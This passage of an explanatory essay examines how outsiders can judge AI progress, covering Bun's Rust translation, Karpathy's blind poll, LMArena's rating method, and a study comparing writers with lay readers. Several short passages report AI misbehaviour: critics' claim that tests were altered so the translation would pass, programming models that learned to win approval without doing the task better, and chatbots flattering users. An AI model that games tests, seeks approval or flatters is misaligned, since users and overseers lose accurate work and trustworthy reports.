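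Critics also claim, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, that Bun's developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner writes that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't rule out changing them. Some changes could be reasonable. One old test required Bun to give an error when it met data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version failed this test because it needed less working memory and could read the data. Someone has to read and understand a test to tell whether changing it was reasonable or cheating.

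### What outsiders found

Prisma, a company that runs customers' apps on Bun, tested the new version against two failures it kept seeing in the old one. In the first test, a program read the same file over and over. On the old version, its memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system shut it down. On the new version, it stayed below about 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. The other failure was that database connections stopped working after a machine had been paused. In Prisma's tests, the new version recovered.

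These are outcome checks by people outside Anthropic. But Prisma chose them because the old version failed them, so they could reveal improvements but not new faults. Prisma then launched its hosting service on the new version, which is a broader test, but it still thinks people need to audit the unsafe code and review the translation.

Many other people were using the Rust version without knowing it. Willison (2026) searched the files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux after the switch and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". That so few people noticed is good evidence against frequent crashes but weak evidence about rare faults, since nobody would notice the leap-year bug before 2100 either.

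Sceptics looked at signs that don't require reading the code. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, observed on 27 July that the team still hadn't made a regular release. The number of proposed changes from Bun's automated contributor awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists missed release dates and puts the total number of waiting changes above 5,000. A layperson can count these things but can't easily interpret them. Thousands of waiting changes might mean that the code is full of faults, or that a program is proposing changes faster than anyone can read them.

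The regular release, version 1.4, came out on 20 August. According to Bun's announcement (2026), it fixes more than 2,900 issues and passes 1,517 more tests from the test suite of Node.js, an older and more widely used rival. These tests are useful additional evidence because the people who wrote them had no stake in the translation. But they can't isolate the translation's effect, because the release also includes months of other work. Version 1.4.1 (2026) fixed another 202 issues two weeks later, and that total doesn't separate faults caused by the translation from older ones either.

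The cause of Bun's improvements is also in doubt. Sumner reports that one demanding job, repeated 2,000 times, used 609 megabytes of memory in the new version and 6,745 in the old one, and that Bun became 2 to 5 per cent faster. Kelley replies that the extra speed comes from a technique that Zig also supports. A user who knows nothing about either language can confirm that the new version is faster, but cannot tell whether Sumner or Kelley is right about the cause.

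Outsiders still find it hardest to judge how easy the new code is to change. Sumner finds that it feels much like the old code, and Prisma's engineers found it easier to contribute to, but neither comparison was blind. Outside Rust programmers could get closer to a blind comparison by reviewing a random sample, as METR's maintainers did, with human translations of other parts of Bun mixed in.

The reviewers could read a sample of the code. Sumner puts the Rust code at about 780,000 lines, or 7,800 passages of 100 lines. Reading 300 of those passages would take about 60 hours at the assumed rate. If the reviewers overlooked no serious faults and found none in the sample, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all passages contain one. That could still leave more than 70 passages with serious faults in a program that millions of people use.

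## Chatbots and AI prose: blind votes by the public and by experts

Unlike a program, a poem can't be tested by running it. To find out which of two chatbots writes better, people often use a *blind comparison*, in which someone chooses between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Websites have collected millions of these votes. They show which answer people prefer, but a voter who chooses the weaker answer may have been unable to see the difference, or may have seen it and wanted something else.

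### Karpathy's five prompts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran an informal vote of this kind in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. He expected the improvement to be subtle. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes Karpathy recalling a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, and clear examples were hard to find.

Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* quotes part of Karpathy's description of the poll. People saw one answer from each model, voted for the better one, and waited eight hours to learn which model wrote each answer. *GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, gives the results.

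| What GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had to write | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A comic exchange of insults between the two models | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient myth | 35% |
| A nostalgic poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with imposter syndrome | 36% |

Voters preferred the older model in four of five cases, while Karpathy preferred the newer one in all five. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), a summary of a technology show, he attributed the difference to "high taste". He could see a punchier insult or a more sophisticated rhyme scheme that casual users missed. One person replied that the voters had poor taste.

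But experienced users disagreed too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about new AI models for a living, says in *On GPT-4.5* that he sided with the public on four of the five prompts. He voted for GPT-4 three times, though he thought both answers were bad in each of those pairs. He also quotes Nabeel Qureshi, who found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious. Mowshowitz thinks taste is real but warns that the word can become circular, meaning only whatever people with taste prefer.

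Karpathy chose the five prompts himself, and all were playful. The voters were whoever saw his posts and chose to vote. He knew which model had written which answer, so his own preferences weren't blind. With only five prompts, the older model would win at least four about 19 per cent of the time even if each model were equally likely to win any given prompt. Karpathy later wrote that he feared such informal tests were misleading, with too much room for confirmation bias and too small a sample, and that he didn't really know how good the models were.

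### OpenAI's testers and the GPT-5 website

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that the company's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, a later model than the original GPT-4, in 56.8, 63.2 and 57.0 per cent of queries in three categories. The highest figure was for professional queries, according to a comment by Nathan Labenz that Mowshowitz quotes. These figures deserve some caution because OpenAI was selling the model, but they cover a wider range of requests than five jokes and poems.

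A win rate of 57 per cent may be less feeble than it sounds. Labenz points out that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30, and few people doubt that GPT-4 was a big improvement. A low win rate can also hide a large advantage on some questions. Suppose one model gives a clearly better answer to 14 per cent of prompts, and on the rest the two answers are so alike that voters choose at random. The better model will win 57 per cent of the votes (14 plus half of 86). It could also win 57 per cent by being very slightly better on every prompt, and the total doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Mowshowitz would have liked a button for "about the same", which would help.

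In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users complained about the new model's cold tone that OpenAI brought the old one back within a day. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models blind, over 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5.

People who post their results aren't a random sample, and the short test doesn't measure a person's preference reliably. Someone who prefers GPT-5's answers 55 per cent of the time would still come out as a GPT-4o supporter in about 41 per cent of five-round tests. So even if every visitor had the same mild preference, the results would look like those of a public divided into two camps.

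The developer also removed much of what distinguished the models. Both were told to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise they would have been too easy to tell apart, and GPT-5 ran without its ability to reason before answering. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5 makes 80 per cent fewer factual errors than its predecessor, but only when it reasons first.

### Three explanations of a vote

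Voters may prefer the model that experts think is worse because they can't tell which answer is better. Or the prompts may be too easy to show a difference between the models, just as an ordinary sudoku doesn't show the difference between a good solver and a brilliant one. Or voters may see the difference but want something else, such as a plain rhyme or a warmer tone.

Blind votes by experts would show whether the prompts are too easy. If experts also split evenly, and agree only when the prompts get harder, the original answers probably didn't differ much. If experts agree on the original prompts, they are responding to something in the answers that other voters don't notice or don't want.

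To find out whether lay voters can't see the difference or see it but have other tastes, researchers could ask them to guess which answer an expert would choose. Voters with other tastes should guess well and still vote the other way, while those who can't see the difference should guess badly. Researchers could also explain the difference to the voters. Nguyen's student accepted his adviser's arguments once he had heard them, so a voter who overlooked a clever rhyme scheme should sometimes change sides after someone points it out, while a voter who finds such schemes annoying shouldn't.

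The totals from Karpathy's poll are less informative. People who see no difference should split roughly evenly, so a vote of 35 per cent suggests that they noticed something, provided at least a few hundred took part. But what they noticed may have misled them. Voters who mistake a neat, predictable rhyme for skill will reliably choose the worse poem, just as spectators in the chess model who object to sound moves can end up preferring the weaker player. We cannot distinguish this mistake from a difference in taste using the totals alone.

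Easy prompts can't explain a vote of 35 per cent either, because they should produce a vote near 50. But they may explain other comparisons. A reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap* asked GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o for a short poem about a rainy afternoon in New York, and found the results "amazingly similar". Yet OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 got 62.5 per cent right and GPT-4o 38.2 per cent. Prompts for a poem about a rainy afternoon or a black hole's to-do list give a model few facts to get wrong.

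### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena collects blind votes on a far larger scale. It started at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and took the name Arena in January 2026. According to Willison, a visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models picked at random, and chooses a favourite. By 11 April 2026 the text leaderboard drew on 5,781,909 votes about 339 models, according to MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026).

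Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model. Each chatbot gets a score *β*, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B is

1/(1 + e^(−(*β*A − *β*B))).

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. The formula is the Elo formula on another scale, with one unit of *β* equal to about 174 Elo points. If voters prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 60 per cent of the time, each gap is about 70 Elo points. The model then predicts that A will beat C in 69 per cent of votes, even if nobody has compared A with C.

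That prediction assumes that models rank in the same order whatever people ask for. According to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a paper that uses LMArena's data, averaging over users and prompts hides differences that depend on both. The paper therefore trains a language model to score chatbots separately for each prompt, so that one chatbot can rank first for proofs and another for limericks.

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. They tend to favour long answers and, to a lesser extent, those with headings, lists and bold type. LMArena's "style control" estimates these effects by adding terms to the equation, for example

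*β*A − *β*B + *γ* × (length of A − length of B),

where *γ* measures how much voters favour length. Suppose a chatbot wins 60 per cent of votes against an equally good rival purely because it writes more. Without the correction it will seem about 70 points better, and with it the gap disappears. The correction can also overshoot. If an answer is longer because it includes a step that the other one left out, some of the credit that the chatbot deserves goes to *γ* instead. An Arena post on "sentiment control" applies the same idea to emotional tone, because recent models seemed more expressive than their predecessors.

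Developers can tune a model to win votes. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to optimise for human preference. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the released version had no such tuning, "so it's further down" in the rankings. Wen and colleagues' programming models likewise learned to win approval without doing the task any better. Running tests on the programs can reveal this, but there is no equivalent test for a chat.

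Some companies also tested several private variants of a model on the site, according to researchers quoted by Willison who had entered an open model called Aya Expanse. This can raise a rating without improving the model. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

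A difference of fifteen points matters because the top models are so close together. Local AI Master (2026), an unofficial guide, put the top models of June 2026 within about 55 points of one another, the narrowest spread it had recorded. At a gap of 55 points, voters prefer the higher-rated model 58 per cent of the time. One person would need more than 100 blind comparisons to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that preference alone. Pooling millions of votes gives a precise measure of a gap that individual voters will hardly notice.

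### Harder prompts from expert users

In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users, to distinguish between the leading models and test them on expert-level problems from real work. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* then compared general and expert prompts for 139 models rated at least 1,300, 42 of which reason before they answer. It reports that, with style control applied, the expert rankings separate the best models more clearly.

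We would expect this if ordinary prompts are too easy. In the coin-toss example, a model that was clearly better on 14 per cent of prompts won 57 per cent of votes, a gap of about 50 Elo points. If it is clearly better on half the prompts in a harder set, it should win 75 per cent, a gap of about 190 points.

But harder prompts only help if voters can judge the answers. Someone who asks for help with a tax return they don't understand isn't in a good position to judge the reply. If a model would win 75 per cent of votes when voters always recognise the better answer, it would win only 62.5 per cent when they recognise it half the time and guess otherwise. That would cut the rating gap between the two models by more than half.

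Arena Expert changes both the prompts and the voters, because the people who write expert prompts also judge the answers. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from harder questions and how much from better judges. LMArena could separate the two by having ordinary users judge answers to experts' prompts and experts judge answers to ordinary prompts. Even then, the votes wouldn't test how well the answers work in practice. For example, a lawyer may be right to prefer one draft contract, even though no court has tested it.

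### Writers and general readers judge the same prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment that gave experts and lay readers the same literary texts. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, each imitated well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, they received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and an outline of what to write in up to 450 words. They could take as long as they liked and earned $75 a passage.

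GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions for 50 authors. For 30 living authors, the researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete books except for the passage that everyone had to imitate.

The writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own work. For each pair, some judges chose the better passage, while others also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. Nobody told the judges which passages came from AI. Altogether they made 10,920 choices.

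Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 5.42 means that readers chose the AI passage about 70 per cent of the time, since 70/30 divided by 30/70 is about 5.4. The table converts all their ratios to percentages this way.

| Judges and question | Chose AI that had only instructions and extracts | Chose AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
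|---|---|---|
| Writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The writers clearly preferred the human passages to the ordinary AI ones, so the prompts were hard enough to reveal a difference. General readers didn't share that preference, and their answers to the two questions suggest different reasons why.

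The judges compared each passage's style with an original they had in front of them, so taste should matter less here. The writers chose the human passage seven times in ten, while general readers split almost evenly, probably because they couldn't see the difference. General readers could see a bigger difference, since they chose the fine-tuned imitation four times in five.

They leaned towards the AI on quality, and with so many votes this is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that the writers and 131 lay judges gave in the same experiment. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Writers said more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One lay judge noticed the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who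 is known for them, but complained that they were unbearable.

Lay readers may not have noticed some other features. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary AI passages. The more confident Pangram was that a machine had written a passage, the less the writers liked it, and clichés accounted for part of this. Lay readers were much less sensitive to whatever Pangram was detecting. They may have missed the clichés, or noticed them and not minded. Asking them to guess the writers' choices would have helped to show which.

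The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. On the quality of the ordinary AI passages, their kappa was 0.08, while the writers' was 0.41. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Averaging the verdicts of 19 general readers per pair makes up for much of this disagreement, and two separate groups of 19 would give results that correlate at about 0.6. But as with crowds who rate surgeons, adding more people would measure general taste more precisely without bringing it any closer to the writers' taste.

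Once the AI was fine-tuned, the writers switched to slightly preferring its prose and strongly preferring its imitations. Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned passages as AI-written. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted majority verdicts on these passages, they found no significant difference between experts and lay judges. In the larger analysis of individual votes, lay judges still favoured the AI by a wider margin than experts did.

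The researchers didn't compare the AI's passages with the original authors' writing, because judges might have known the originals or found them online. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI writes as well as Han Kang. The human writers were imitating another author's style from 20 extracts, while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything that author had published, on average 583 times as much text. The study also used only 30 fine-tuned passages, each in three pairs. And 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can construct a plot.

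The writers' verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. In later interviews with 21 of them, one admitted looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing the easier text over the more original one, as lay readers did. Another had expected to recognize the AI passages and was "pretty horrified" to learn which ones they were.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as support a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. The large sample makes that figure precise, but a split this close to even could arise because readers were indifferent, the passages were similar, or two groups of readers had opposite tastes.

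### Progress on tasks most people never try

If everyday requests are so easy that good models handle them as well as better ones do, AI could improve a great deal without most people noticing. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this argument in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (TIME, 8 January 2025), after a wave of articles claiming that AI progress had stalled. He wrote that progress was continuing but had moved to tasks that most people never attempt.

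Lovely's examples were all expert work. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest questions in a set of PhD-level science problems. OpenAI's o1 outscored human specialists on them by September 2024, and its successor o3 did better still in December. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4 per cent to about 72 per cent in a year. In METR's tests of machine-learning engineering, AI agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the median engineer won when there was more time. Meanwhile, ordinary users still saw chatbots miscount the letters in "strawberry". Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would ignore progress they couldn't see for themselves.

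Later results in mathematics strongly support him. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

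The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a set that Epoch corrected in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent overall would have meant only about 9 per cent on the sound problems.

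Some of Lovely's other evidence has held up less well. OpenAI's audit has since cast doubt on SWE-bench Verified scores, and METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. TIME also removed a reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers that, according to the correction, MIT had since retracted. Better test scores were real progress but didn't always mean experts got more done.

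A mathematics score also can't show what the public noticed, and the evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Willison quotes a Financial Times column from August 2025 that described casual users as unimpressed by OpenAI's latest model and suggested that its strength might lie in coding. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5*, a reader recalls that in 2023 the cases where GPT-4 behaved very differently from its predecessor were obscure or tricky. They were easy to find for people who looked, but people who didn't look could easily think the models were alike.

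### Whether a gain that nobody notices matters

Some critics think such gains are worth little to people who can't see them. Reece Rogers of Wired, quoted by Investing.com, called GPT-4.5 very expensive for "marginal gains only seasoned chatbot users might notice". Developers paid $75 per million input tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. TBPN Digest also complains that the model's improvements didn't change what people did.

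This argument is strong for jokes and poems. Someone who asks for a funny to-do list wants to enjoy reading it. If they enjoy the older model's version more, Karpathy's opinion of the cadence is no reason to pay thirty times as much. VentureBeat quotes a Reddit user who recognized that GPT-5 was much better for research and coding but found GPT-4o more useful for inventing characters and untangling plots.

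The argument is weaker when people want a correct answer. By OpenAI's figures, someone who asks 100 questions like those in SimpleQA will get about 24 more right answers from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o. They won't notice unless they look the answers up, but they will be better informed. Similarly, patients of the surgeons whom colleagues rated highest had fewer complications, even though the patients couldn't judge an operation.

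People can even dislike an improvement. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI cut the share of GPT-5's answers that flattered users or agreed with them too readily from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent, and many users found the new model cold. A person with a mistaken theory may well prefer a chatbot that praises it, and their blind vote counts as much as anyone else's.
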